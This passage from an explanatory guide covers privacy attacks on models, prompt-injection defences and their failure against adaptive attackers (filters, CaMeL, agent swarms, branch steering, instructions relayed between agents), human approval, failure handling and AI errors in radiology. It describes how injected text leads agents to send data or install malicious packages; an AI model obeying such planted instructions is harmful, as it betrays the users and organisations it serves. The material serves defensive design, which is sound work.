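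The number of possible members also matters. If a clinic trained its model on 2,000 of the 200,000 people in a city, the second attack would correctly flag 220 members and wrongly flag 1,980 other people, so only one flagged person in ten would be a member. An attacker who already suspects that one particular man is a member has much better odds of being right.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced a stronger method in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2017). They trained imitation models on similar data. Because they knew which records those models had been trained on, they could learn how a model's answers differ between those records (members) and others (non-members). On hospital discharge records from Texas, the attack was more than 70% accurate in a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, where guessing would score 50%. Here, 70% accuracy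 is an advantage (true-positive rate minus false-positive rate) of 40 points.

Large language models have proved harder to attack. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues tested models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found that attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. This is likely because the models train on huge amounts of text, most of it only a few times, and because passages outside the training data often closely resemble passages in it. They also found that an attack can appear to work when it only distinguishes older text from newer.

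The risk is therefore small for a model trained briefly on a large and varied collection, particularly if it returns only a label and the attacker has no candidate record to test. It is larger for a model that a clinic has fine-tuned with many passes over data from a few hundred of its own patients. A patient with an unusual scan may also be easy to identify even when an attack does little better than chance on average. The wholesaler doesn't train a model, so its invoices face this risk only if its provider trains on them.

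### A limit on what anyone can infer

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect the trained model. The usual method caps each training example's influence on the weights and adds random noise. Two numbers, *ε* and *δ*, describe the guarantee. A lower *ε* means stronger privacy, and *δ* is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails.

Imagine training the model twice, once with a patient's record and once without it. Differential privacy guarantees that any outcome is at most *e*^*ε* times as likely with the record as without it, plus *δ*. One possible outcome is that the attacker says "this patient was in the data". Its probability is the TPR if the record was there and the FPR if it wasn't, so

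TPR ≤ *e*^*ε* × FPR + *δ*.

For *ε* = 1, a negligible *δ* and a false positive rate of 1%, the true positive rate is at most 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%, so the attacker's advantage (the difference between the two rates) is at most about 1.7 percentage points. An attacker who wrongly flags 10 of every 1,000 non-members can expect to identify at most about 27 of every 1,000 members, however much computing power they have.

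An attacker who accepts more false positives can identify more members. With the same *ε*, the guarantee allows a TPR of 73% at an FPR of 27%. As *ε* grows, the guarantee soon stops being useful. At *ε* = 8, *e*^*ε* is about 2,981, so the formula permits an attacker with a 1% FPR to identify practically every member. Real attacks may identify far fewer members than the formula allows, but the evidence for that extra protection is experimental rather than a proof.

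The team also has to check what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers single scans and a patient contributed three, *ε* triples for that patient. With *ε* = 1 per scan, the limit at a 1% FPR rises from 2.7% to about 20%. Noise also makes the model less accurate, and accuracy may drop most for patients with rare conditions, because the training data has few examples of them. Adding noise during training doesn't protect documents in a search index or a prompt, because the model isn't trained on them.

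### Recovering text from embeddings

An attacker who steals the embeddings in a retrieval index may be able to recover the original text, so the index needs as much protection as the documents. Some teams protect it less carefully because embeddings look like meaningless lists of numbers. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) describes a program that guesses a text, computes its embedding, compares that with the stolen one and corrects the guess, repeating these steps many times. The program recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, as well as patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes.

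To recover text, the attacker needs the stored embeddings and the ability to run the same embedding model on new text. Passages longer than 32 tokens are harder to recover exactly. An ordinary user of the council's tender application sees answers but not embeddings, so the risk to the council comes mainly from a stolen backup or from the company that hosts the index. The council should apply the same access rules to the index as to the tenders, and delete a tender's embeddings when it deletes the tender.

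### Harms to the people in the data

While STRIDE covers attacks on the system, LINDDUN is a checklist of ways the system could harm the privacy of the people whose data it holds, even when it works as its makers intended. It is named after the initials of its seven types of threat.

| Threat type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Connecting data about the same person | Two anonymous scans share a rare implant |
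| Identifying | Learning whose data it is | Age, sex and scan date reveal a patient |
| Non-repudiation | A person cannot deny something they did or said | A log proves that an employee asked about reporting misconduct |
| Detecting | Learning that data exists without reading it | An assistant confirms that a disciplinary file exists |
| Data disclosure | Collecting, keeping or sharing more than necessary | The provider receives a whole CV when the task needed one page |
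| Unawareness | People do not know about the processing or cannot influence it | Nobody tells patients that an outside model reads their scans |
| Non-compliance | Breaking privacy law or the organisation's own policy | Logs outlast the promised deletion date |

The two checklists can conflict. STRIDE lists repudiation as a threat, so a team that follows it will keep detailed logs of who asked what. LINDDUN lists non-repudiation as a threat, because the same logs can expose an employee who asked the assistant how to report a manager. The team can keep the logs for less time and limit who reads them, but it has to decide how much evidence it is willing to lose, a decision that a security checklist alone would not prompt.

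Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues (*PriMod4AI*, 2026) argue that LINDDUN misses attacks on the model itself, such as membership inference and the reconstruction of training data. They combine LINDDUN with a second catalogue of AI-specific threats, drawn from about 30 publications. For each flow in a data flow diagram, their program retrieves the seven most relevant catalogue entries and asks a language model which threats apply. The output lists each threat with an explanation, its source and the stage at which it arises.

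The researchers tested the program on a face authentication system and an autonomous driving system. They compared its results with those of PILLAR, an older automated tool, after an analyst filtered PILLAR's output. The program reproduced between 77.5% and 85.2% of the LINDDUN categories that PILLAR assigned to the same flows. No expert had prepared a correct list of AI-specific threats, so the researchers measured how closely two language models agreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.75 for face authentication and 0.69 for driving.

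Two models that agree could still both miss the same threat. The counting method was also lenient. It merged two threat names if more than a fifth of their combined words matched, so "data poisoning" and "data leakage" would count as the same threat. Even so, one model found nine types of AI-specific threat in the face authentication system and the other found five. A hospital could use such a program to draft a list of threats, but it would need someone who knows the system to check each entry and someone who can speak for patients to identify what is missing.

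## Which defences hold against an attacker who adapts?

Some defences against prompt injection try to keep an attacker from deceiving the model. A classifier may scan incoming text for attacks, the harness may mark outside text so that the model treats it as data, or the developer may train the model to ignore instructions in documents. Other defences assume that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and limit what it can do when that happens. They include least privilege (giving each component only the access its task requires), isolation, restricted network access and fixed workflows, in which outside text cannot change the steps.

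An attacker who fails to get past a classifier can reword the attack and try again, but rewording can't give the application a permission it lacks. For example, the wholesaler's application can't change a supplier's bank details through its read-only login, however an invoice is worded.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a filter lets through 1% of malicious documents and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chance of the next. The probability that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

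1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

To keep the attacker's chance of getting at least one malicious document through in 300 attempts below 5%, the filter could miss no more than about one in 5,850. A fraudster can send the wholesaler 300 invoices at almost no cost unless the mail system limits the number.

Real attempts are often not independent. An attacker who sends the same file 300 times to a filter that always gives the same verdict has in effect made one attempt. Language models' responses vary more, so even repeating identical text helps the attacker a little. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimates that ten differently worded attempts would deceive a small open model 99.6% of the time, compared with 93.6% for one wording sent ten times.

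An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed much more often than the formula predicts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, first with a ready-made attack and then with up to 64 attempts per task, revised in response to what the agent did. The middle column below shows the formula's prediction based on the ready-made attack's success rate.

| Model | Ready-made attack | Predicted for 64 independent attempts | Measured with up to 64 adapted attempts |
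|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |

The prediction is far too high for Sonnet 5 and too low for the other three. The formula treats every task as equally vulnerable, but Sonnet 5 probably resisted on some tasks whatever the attacker tried, so further attempts on those tasks did not help. The attacker evidently improved with practice against GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 looked the safest of the four under the ready-made attack, so a buyer who compared only those figures would have chosen wrongly.

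Short tests can also mislead. In one experiment in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an attacker who adapted over ten turns did no better than one who repeated the first turn. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran campaigns of 500 rounds against defences meant to stop a model from revealing information. The strongest defences that relied on a model held for 247 to 277 rounds and then collapsed, so a 200-round test would have missed their failure.

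An attacker needs feedback to adapt, and an application can restrict that feedback. A fraudster who emails the wholesaler gets only a fixed acknowledgement and can't see how close the attempt came to working. But anyone can rent the same commercial model, and often buy the same filter, to practise on first.

### What happened when researchers retested published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) retested 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its own rules. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, often after testing against a fixed set of known attacks. The retest used programs that proposed an attack, scored the result and revised the attack, as well as a competition with more than 500 human participants. Attacks succeeded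 more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Two defences, marking off untrusted text and repeating the user's request after it, each cut the success rate of standard attacks to as little as 1%, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters missed over 90% of adapted attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, missed 71%. MELON runs the model a second time on a harmless task and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. It failed 76% of the time, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, and at least one human participant succeeded in every scenario.

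These attackers had plenty of computing power, and the program attacking the filters had access to each filter's confidence score. A criminal may lack these advantages. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken, not the resources needed to break it. They still call filters "useful—but limited", because a filter is easy to install and blocks unsophisticated attacks.

A filter can also alert the wholesaler to an attack. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of success, an attacker will trip the filter 99 times on average before getting through, which gives the wholesaler time to block the sender if somebody reads the alerts. The filter gives no warning of an attacker who has practised elsewhere. Microsoft's classifier let the EchoLeak email through, so it raised no alert.

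### Measurements on newer models

Developers have since made their models harder to deceive. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan tested 13 leading models with 272,000 attacks. Every model was deceived at times, but attack success rates ranged from only 0.5% to 8.5%. When attacks from that competition are replayed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, fewer than 1% succeed. Replayed attacks don't change in response to a model's defences, so researchers at Google DeepMind asked whether an adaptive attacker could still succeed.

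In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents work together to attack a target model in each of 100 scenarios. The agents shared notes and their best results, and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. An attack succeeded if the target model made a particular tool call unrelated to the user's request. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted in 87% of scenarios over the first 150 attempts but in only 66% over all 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10%, and three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resisted in 1% each.

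The attacking agents also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When they ran on weaker Gemini models, Argon resisted every scenario for the first 150 attempts. A model's resistance therefore depends on which models attackers can use, and it may fall after release even if the model has not changed.

The test probably overstates the risk to a finished product. The researchers switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model, and most of the requested actions were harmless, so a model trained to recognise dangerous actions would be less likely to refuse them. A smaller test on the older Gemini 3.6 Flash kept those defences on and used malicious goals from the AgentDojo benchmark. A similar attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. That is still too often for a service that pays invoices, and 25 attempts is a low limit for an attacker.

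Training against adaptive attacks raises the attacker's costs. *SecPO* (2026) describes a method that cut attack success rates about tenfold on an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, and raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90. This may deter someone who attacks thousands of strangers for small gains, but not a fraudster who hopes to divert an £80,000 payment. In many of the attacks that still succeeded, the attacker presented the unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one benchmark, the model completed the user's task in about half of these cases, so a user who checked only that the work was done would not notice the attack.

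Filters also hinder honest users. When *AutoDojo* (2026) added PIGuard to DeepSeek-v4-Pro, fixed attacks stopped working, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Adapted attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. The same study found that attacks succeed more often when users leave more of the decision to the agent, so "Pay invoice 4417 to the account in the register" is a safer request than "deal with my post". On banking tasks with an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate ranged from 66.7% for the most open-ended requests to 13.9% for fully specified ones.

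One kind of filter, a check on the model's output, prevented any leaks across 15,000 attacks in the 500-round campaigns. Checking for a known secret is unusually easy, because the filter can compare the output with the secret itself. The scanner around GitHub's Copilot agent, which had to recognise any credential, missed encoded ones.

### Fixing the plan before reading the document

An application can also limit what a deceived model can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. Each design gives up some flexibility.

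| Pattern | How it works | Main cost | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It can't handle requests nobody foresaw | Get the wrong listed action chosen |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading outside text | It can't change course after reading | Alter what goes into a permitted call, such as the body of an email |
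| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Some tasks don't divide this way | Get their own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never sees outside text, and another reads it but has no tools | The planning model can't react to what the text says | Falsify what the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, which calls tools and a reading model | The program must allow for every case | Falsify the values the program uses |
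| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The answer can't reflect details the user gave | Influence the step that used the request |

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. Suppose an official asks the council's application to find the price in the cleaning company's tender and email it to the finance team. A planning model receives this request but not the tender. It writes a program that opens the tender, extracts the price and sends one email to the finance team's address.

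Ordinary software, called the interpreter, then runs the program. When the program needs the price, the interpreter gives the tender to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value. The interpreter tags that value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against the council's policies. One policy might forbid sending email to an address taken from a tender.

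If the tender contains a hidden request for the rival bids, the quarantined model may well try to comply, but it can't open a file or send a message. The planning model never reads the hidden text, and the program already contains the only email it will send, so the attacker can't add another however often they reword the request.

With this protection, agents complete fewer tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks that several agents carried out together. The share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planner has to write a program that handles a document's contents without seeing them, and stronger models seem to be better at this.

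Those runs had no policies enabled. With policies enforced, CaMeL completed only 37.5% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, about half as many as without them, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). The size of the loss is uncertain because that paper promotes a competing system and the banking set has only 16 user tasks. Strict policies plausibly block some legitimate work.

### What a fixed plan does not protect

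An attacker can still deceive the quarantined model into returning a false value in a field that the plan allows. For example, the tender may say £120,000 while hidden text leads the model to report £90,000. The tag correctly records that the figure came from the tender, but not whether it is true. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) concludes from a formal analysis that an injection into a dual-LLM agent cannot add a call and can only make an answer wrong. *BrowseSafe++* suggests that wrong answers are also easier to cause than changes in the application. Its attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded in 40.57% of cases when they only had to change the answer, but in 7.90% when they had to change something in the application.

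A false value can also decide which branch of a plan runs. If the council's program sends bids under £100,000 for quick approval, the false £90,000 puts the tender in that queue. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. They studied agents that look at a screen and click, and showed that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could trick an agent into clicking it, because the plan allowed clicks on real notices. Policies help little there, because a click has no fixed meaning for a rule to check. These agents also kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models working without the restriction.

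Tags can also leak information. A refusal may reveal private data if an attacker can see the full text of the request that the policy refused. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* finds that showing only the name of the refused tool is harmless in the plan it analysed. A council that copies refused requests into a shared log would lose that protection.

The guarantee may also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents, each running CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents treated the instruction as data, but one of them then put the summary into its message to the third agent, which read that message as an instruction from its user and sent the extra email. The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data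 between agents separately. The fix reduced the share of tasks completed by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and no attack in their security test succeeded against it. But the test used fixed attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL. The case for CaMeL against an adaptive attacker therefore rests mainly on its design rather than on these scores.

A fixed plan doesn't suit a task whose steps come from the document. A developer who asks an assistant to follow a project's setup guide wants it to run the commands in the guide, so nobody can write the plan without reading the guide first. For such tasks, the protection has to come from the machine that runs the commands.

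When a plan exists, software can inspect it before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues translate CaMeL's programs into a form that a tool can search exhaustively for rule violations, such as an action that runs before its approval. The check may reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops.

### Limits for the three systems

The council can remove links and images from the answers its document reader displays, and restrict the messaging tool to registered bidders. To compare tenders, it can have a separate copy of the model read each one and fill in a form with the price, start date and insurance status. If a bidder claims that a competitor has lost its insurance, the form has no field for that claim because it covers only the bidder's own tender. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose the same arrangement for job applications. A dishonest candidate could still inflate their own score,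 as they could with an ordinary lie.

CaMeL would add nothing to the hospital's nodule detector, which already follows a fixed plan: it takes a scan and returns a location and a probability. The hospital fears a false value in one of those permitted fields, which CaMeL would not prevent. Controlling who can supply the scan is more useful. The detector should accept studies only over encrypted connections from authenticated scanners and archives. Scans on discs from other clinics can go to a radiologist without an AI result. The hospital can also let the detector move a case up the queue but never down or off it. A patient whose nodule is missed then keeps their ordinary place in the queue, although an attacker who forged many urgent cases could still delay everyone else.

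The calendar library's code reviewer needs to read a stranger's changes, but it doesn't need a token that can write to the repository. It can run on a temporary machine with no secrets, while a relay on another machine holds the model provider's key and forwards only requests to the model. Guan's attack on Copilot shows why moving the key to another process on the same runner is not enough. A second job, with its own folder, can check the review's format and then post it. Meged told Help Net Security that a harness should check trust again when something uses the output. The reviewer might still praise malicious code, so its verdict should not trigger a merge.

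For assistants that write code, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a quarantined model reduce outside documentation to a list of functions with names of no more than 30 characters. This leaves an attacker very little room to insert an instruction, but it also removes the explanations and examples that make documentation useful.

An agent's sandbox should allow only the network connections its task requires. An attacker may still be able to send data out through those connections, as EchoLeak did through the Teams service, but limits of this kind are easy to test. The team can replace the model's output with the tool call an attacker would want and check whether the harness blocks it, without having to find a prompt that produces that call. *Bounded Agents* tests its own permission checks on a similar assumption, that the attacker already controls which call the model makes.

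### When a person approves each action

Human approval can catch what the other controls miss, including a false value in a permitted field. A buyer who knows that the cleaning company has never charged less than £110,000 may question a bid of £90,000, even if it passes every tag and policy check. Approval also suits actions the user has just requested. Someone who asked an assistant to send an email expects to see a draft, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider checking it on a desktop screen a small burden, though checking it by voice is harder.

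They also warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. They argue this from general principles without measuring it, but Anthropic's study supports the warning, since most of its paid testers let a dangerous command through. The wholesaler's 2,000 invoices a month come to about 95 per working day. If ordinary code uses the account in the register to pay the invoices that match their purchase orders to the penny, perhaps five a day remain for the clerk, who can spend several minutes on each. The wholesaler would first have to revise its rule that a person approves every payment, and decide how large a payment the code may release alone.

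Asking for approval less often doesn't help if the requests are misleading. A reviewer can't see data hidden in non-printing characters, and in GhostApproval the prompt named the wrong file. The approval screen should therefore take the recipient, amount and account from the action the harness is about to carry out, never from the model's description of it, and show the original document beside them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a hijacked coding assistant doesn't have to request anything suspicious. It can write a reference to a malicious package into the code and wait for the developer to install the package when the program fails to build. Because the developer installs the package, no approval prompt appears.

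## What should happen when the AI component is wrong, unavailable or compromised?

Even good defences let some failures through, so a team has to decide in advance what the application does when its AI component fails. The right response depends partly on whether anyone can tell that the component has failed. When the wholesaler's model provider goes offline, invoices stop coming through and a clerk notices within the hour. In a silent failure, the application carries on with a wrong result, or with no result, without warning anyone.

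*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes two silent failures at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group that uses 17 of its own imaging algorithms. Software there uses scan labels to decide which scans to send to each algorithm. After someone changed the description of one type of MRI scan, the software stopped sending those scans to an algorithm that maps nerve fibres in the brain. A separate technical change stopped scans from reaching another algorithm, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy. Neither algorithm crashed, because neither received anything to process. The team noticed when a weekly count showed zero runs.

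An attacker may also cause a failure to trigger the application's response to it. Suppose the wholesaler's service skips the check against purchase orders whenever that check takes more than 30 seconds. A fraudster could then send an invoice with 10,000 lines, so that the check times out and the service proposes the payment anyway.

### Fail open or fail closed

A system fails closed if it stops the operation when a component breaks, and fails open if it continues without that component. A team chooses between them by comparing the harm from waiting with the harm from going ahead.

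| Fault | Response | Type | Cost of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice model or a payment check is down | Hold the payment for a clerk | Closed | Some suppliers receive their money late |
| The nodule detector is down | Send scans to radiologists in the ordinary reading order | Open | Urgent cases lose their early place |
| A security check on a code change does not finish | Block the merge | Closed | Fixes reach users later |

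A supplier can usually wait a few days for payment, but a fraudster won't return the money. A patient may not be able to wait, but a radiologist can read the scan without the detector. The company behind the calendar library may sometimes need to release an urgent fix while its security check is down, so it could let two named developers override the block together and record the reason.

If the hospital suspects that someone has tampered with the detector, it should also disconnect the detector and withdraw its recent results. Radiologists can then continue working without the detector or those results.

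Failing open works only if people have time to take over. When a Mayo Clinic algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed, specialists did the work by hand, and the median turnaround rose from 19 to 44 minutes. A hospital that has cut its radiology staff because of AI may develop a backlog if it has to return to the ordinary reading order.

### No alert is not a negative result

Suppose the detector circles each suspicious nodule and leaves other scans unmarked. If it breaks down, every later scan will look like one it has examined and found clear. A radiologist may then read those scans less carefully than they would have without a detector.

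The viewer should therefore show a status for every scan, such as "nodule found", "no nodule found" or "not analysed". "Not analysed" should be the default, and only a completed result should replace it. Similarly, a code change should count as unchecked until the scanner reports a pass.

Simple counts can reveal a breakdown that the status display misses. The hospital can compare the number of scans sent to the detector with the number of results that come back, and track the share of results that are positive. If the detector normally flags 5% of 200 daily scans, the chance of a day with no flags is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500, so such a day almost certainly means that something has broken.

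### When to accept an output without review

Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong, *L* the cost of an error and *R* the cost of a review. Accepting the output costs *pL* on average. Reviewing it costs *R*, assuming that the reviewer catches every error. The application should accept an output automatically only if

*pL* < *R*, which means *p* < *R*/*L*.

If an error costs €200 and a review costs €2, a review saves money on average when the chance of error is above 1%. At a 3% chance of error, accepting the output without review costs €6 on average, so a review saves €4. At 0.5%, accepting it costs €1 on average, so a review costs €1 more than it saves.

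Reviewers miss some errors. If they catch a share *d* of them, the threshold becomes *R*/(*dL*), which is 2% for a reviewer who catches half. The threshold rises because the review is worth less, but each error still costs as much as before, so the company has to rely more on its automatic check against the purchase order.

The threshold also depends on the amount at stake. A misread invoice costs the wholesaler £300 to correct, so if a review costs £2, the threshold is about 0.67%, which is above the measured error rate of 0.4%. For an £80,000 payment that the wholesaler could not recover, the threshold is 0.0025%, or one error in 40,000.

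No ordinary test can establish such a low rate. If a test of *n* outputs finds no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The wholesaler would need 300 invoices without an error to support a 1% threshold, but 120,000, or five years' worth, to support 0.0025%. A person should therefore check large payments however well the service has performed.

Error rates also vary with the type of document. LayoutLMv2, a document-reading model that Microsoft published in 2020, scored 0.978 out of 1 at finding the company, date, address and total on scanned receipts. On confidentiality agreements it scored 0.852. Newer models may do better, but the gap shows why a supplier's figure for receipts is a poor guide to accuracy on contracts. Errors also accumulate across fields. If each of five fields is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, 4.9% of invoices contain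 at least one error.

The loss *L* should include what other people lose. An employer loses little by rejecting one good applicant, so a rule that counts only the employer's loss would almost never send a rejection for review.

### Why confidence scores can mislead

The rule requires the error probability of each output. Many models supply a confidence score, but it gives that probability only if the model is calibrated, meaning that 99% of the outputs with a score of 99% are right, for example. The wholesaler can test this by grouping past invoices by score and counting the errors in each group. If 30 of 1,000 invoices with a score of 99% are wrong, the application should use an error probability of 3% for that score instead of 1%.

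A model that is well calibrated on common cases may be poorly calibrated on rare ones. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 vision-language models on 200 medical images, half of which showed unusual anatomy, such as an extra finger or two kidneys fused into one. The questions were simple, such as how many kidneys the image showed. The models' average accuracy was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on unusual anatomy, while three medical students scored 83% on the unusual anatomy. For fused kidneys, the models answered "two" 96% of the time.

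When given "Unsure" as an option, leading models chose it for only 2.5% of the unusual images. A rule that sent only uncertain answers to a doctor would therefore have missed nearly all of their errors on these images. Mentioning rare anatomy in the prompt raised most models' accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points, but a large gap remained. GPT-5 did best on unusual anatomy, with a score of 43.9%, and its successors may do better. The results don't apply directly to a detector built for one task.

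An attacker who controls the input can defeat a confidence rule, because confidence scores are calibrated on average across the documents that normally arrive. Suppose one page layout in 10,000 makes the model misread the total with 99.9% confidence. Honest suppliers hardly ever use that layout, so the wholesaler's test results look excellent. A fraudster who discovers it can use it on every invoice, making the error rate on those invoices 100%. A forged account number also won't lower the score if the model reads it correctly. The wholesaler should therefore decide whether to skip a review using facts the sender can't set, such as those in the supplier register and the purchase order.

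### Readers who follow wrong advice

Review by a person is a weak safeguard if the person tends to agree with the AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 (30%) were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and a product in use may be wrong much less often, so radiologists might treat it differently.

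In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read the same 20 scans with and without a commercial product designed to detect aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries. Where the product raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the artery certainly normal 63% of the time without the product but only 23% of the time with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time either way. The product also helped the inexperienced readers, who found every aneurysm with it and only 69% without it. Each group had only three readers, so these percentages are rough.

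For patients with cancer, false reassurance is the greater danger. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of invented breast cases. When the AI understated the risk of a cancer, junior trainees chose the right next step 48% of the time, compared with 92% when its estimate was right. Senior trainees did no worse when the AI understated the risk.

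Screening readers don't always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers who saw a wrong first opinion had about twice the odds of reaching the correct final decision when that opinion came from AI rather than a person. Overall accuracy was still lower with AI as first reader (80.8%, against 85.0% with a person), because the AI raised more false alarms.

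The hospital could ask radiologists to record their own findings before the AI result appears. This would make the second opinion more independent, but reading would probably take longer. In the aneurysm study, where readers looked at the AI result first, average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds.

### Drift

Drift, a loss of accuracy as a tool's inputs change, can happen suddenly. At a Scottish breast screening service, a software upgrade on the mammography machines altered the results of a commercial AI tool that nobody had updated. In a retrospective test, the tool would have recalled 8% to 13% of women each month for further examination before the upgrade and 24% to 39% after it, while the human readers' recall rate hardly changed.

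Screening studies suggest recalibrating the AI when its inputs change. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* found that the make of the equipment had an extreme effect on the score at which the AI should recall a woman, and concludes that any change of equipment would require recalibration. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports good results for Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. When the system was then run on new cases at 12 sites, without affecting care, the inputs had shifted enough to require a new threshold.

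A hospital can detect some changes before it knows whether any diagnosis was wrong. The Mayo Clinic's monitoring raises an alert when a new scanner model appears or an image setting falls outside its previous range. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting two limits in advance, one that triggers an investigation and another that suspends the tool when safety is at risk. After a significant change, the department should retest the tool before switching it back on.

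If no radiologist reads the scans that the AI calls normal, nobody will notice its misses in routine work. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of those scans. If 1% of the scans contain a missed disease and radiologists check ten a day, they will take ten days on average to find the first miss. A larger sample would reveal a problem sooner but use up more of the time that the tool saves.

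### What recalls and incident reports reveal

Recalls give some evidence of how often approved devices go wrong. A recall may remove a product from the market or only correct it, for instance with a software update. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices cleared by the FDA and linked 60 of them (6.3%) to 182 recall events, of which 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all devices cleared by the same route.

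Medical devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for other factors. This association does not show that missing validation caused the recalls, and the study omits software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, by Chen, Teng and colleagues, examined the stated causes of 162 recalls. Software design accounted for 42%, and manufacturers were still investigating another 23%.

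*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The adjusted results are much less certain. Missing information about a study multiplied the estimated recall rate by 1.39, but the plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52 includes no effect. The paper still classes this as increased risk because its threshold is only an 80% probability. The clearest difference in recall rates was between software sold with hardware (12.1%) and software sold alone, such as the nodule detector (2.1%).

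Reported problems with how people used a device were also associated with recalls. Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with such reports. These problems include uses the manufacturer did not expect, which the manufacturer's accuracy tests would not reveal.

Ren and colleagues also searched for incident reports in an FDA database and for safety notices from 18 European countries. They found neither for 826 of the 903 devices, yet those 826 included 22 of the 43 recalled devices. A hospital that finds no reports about its detector therefore can't conclude that the detector is safe. A failure gets reported only if someone notices it and connects it with the device. When a cancer appears a year after a missed nodule, the doctor who finds it may not know that AI was involved.

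### When a coding assistant gets it wrong

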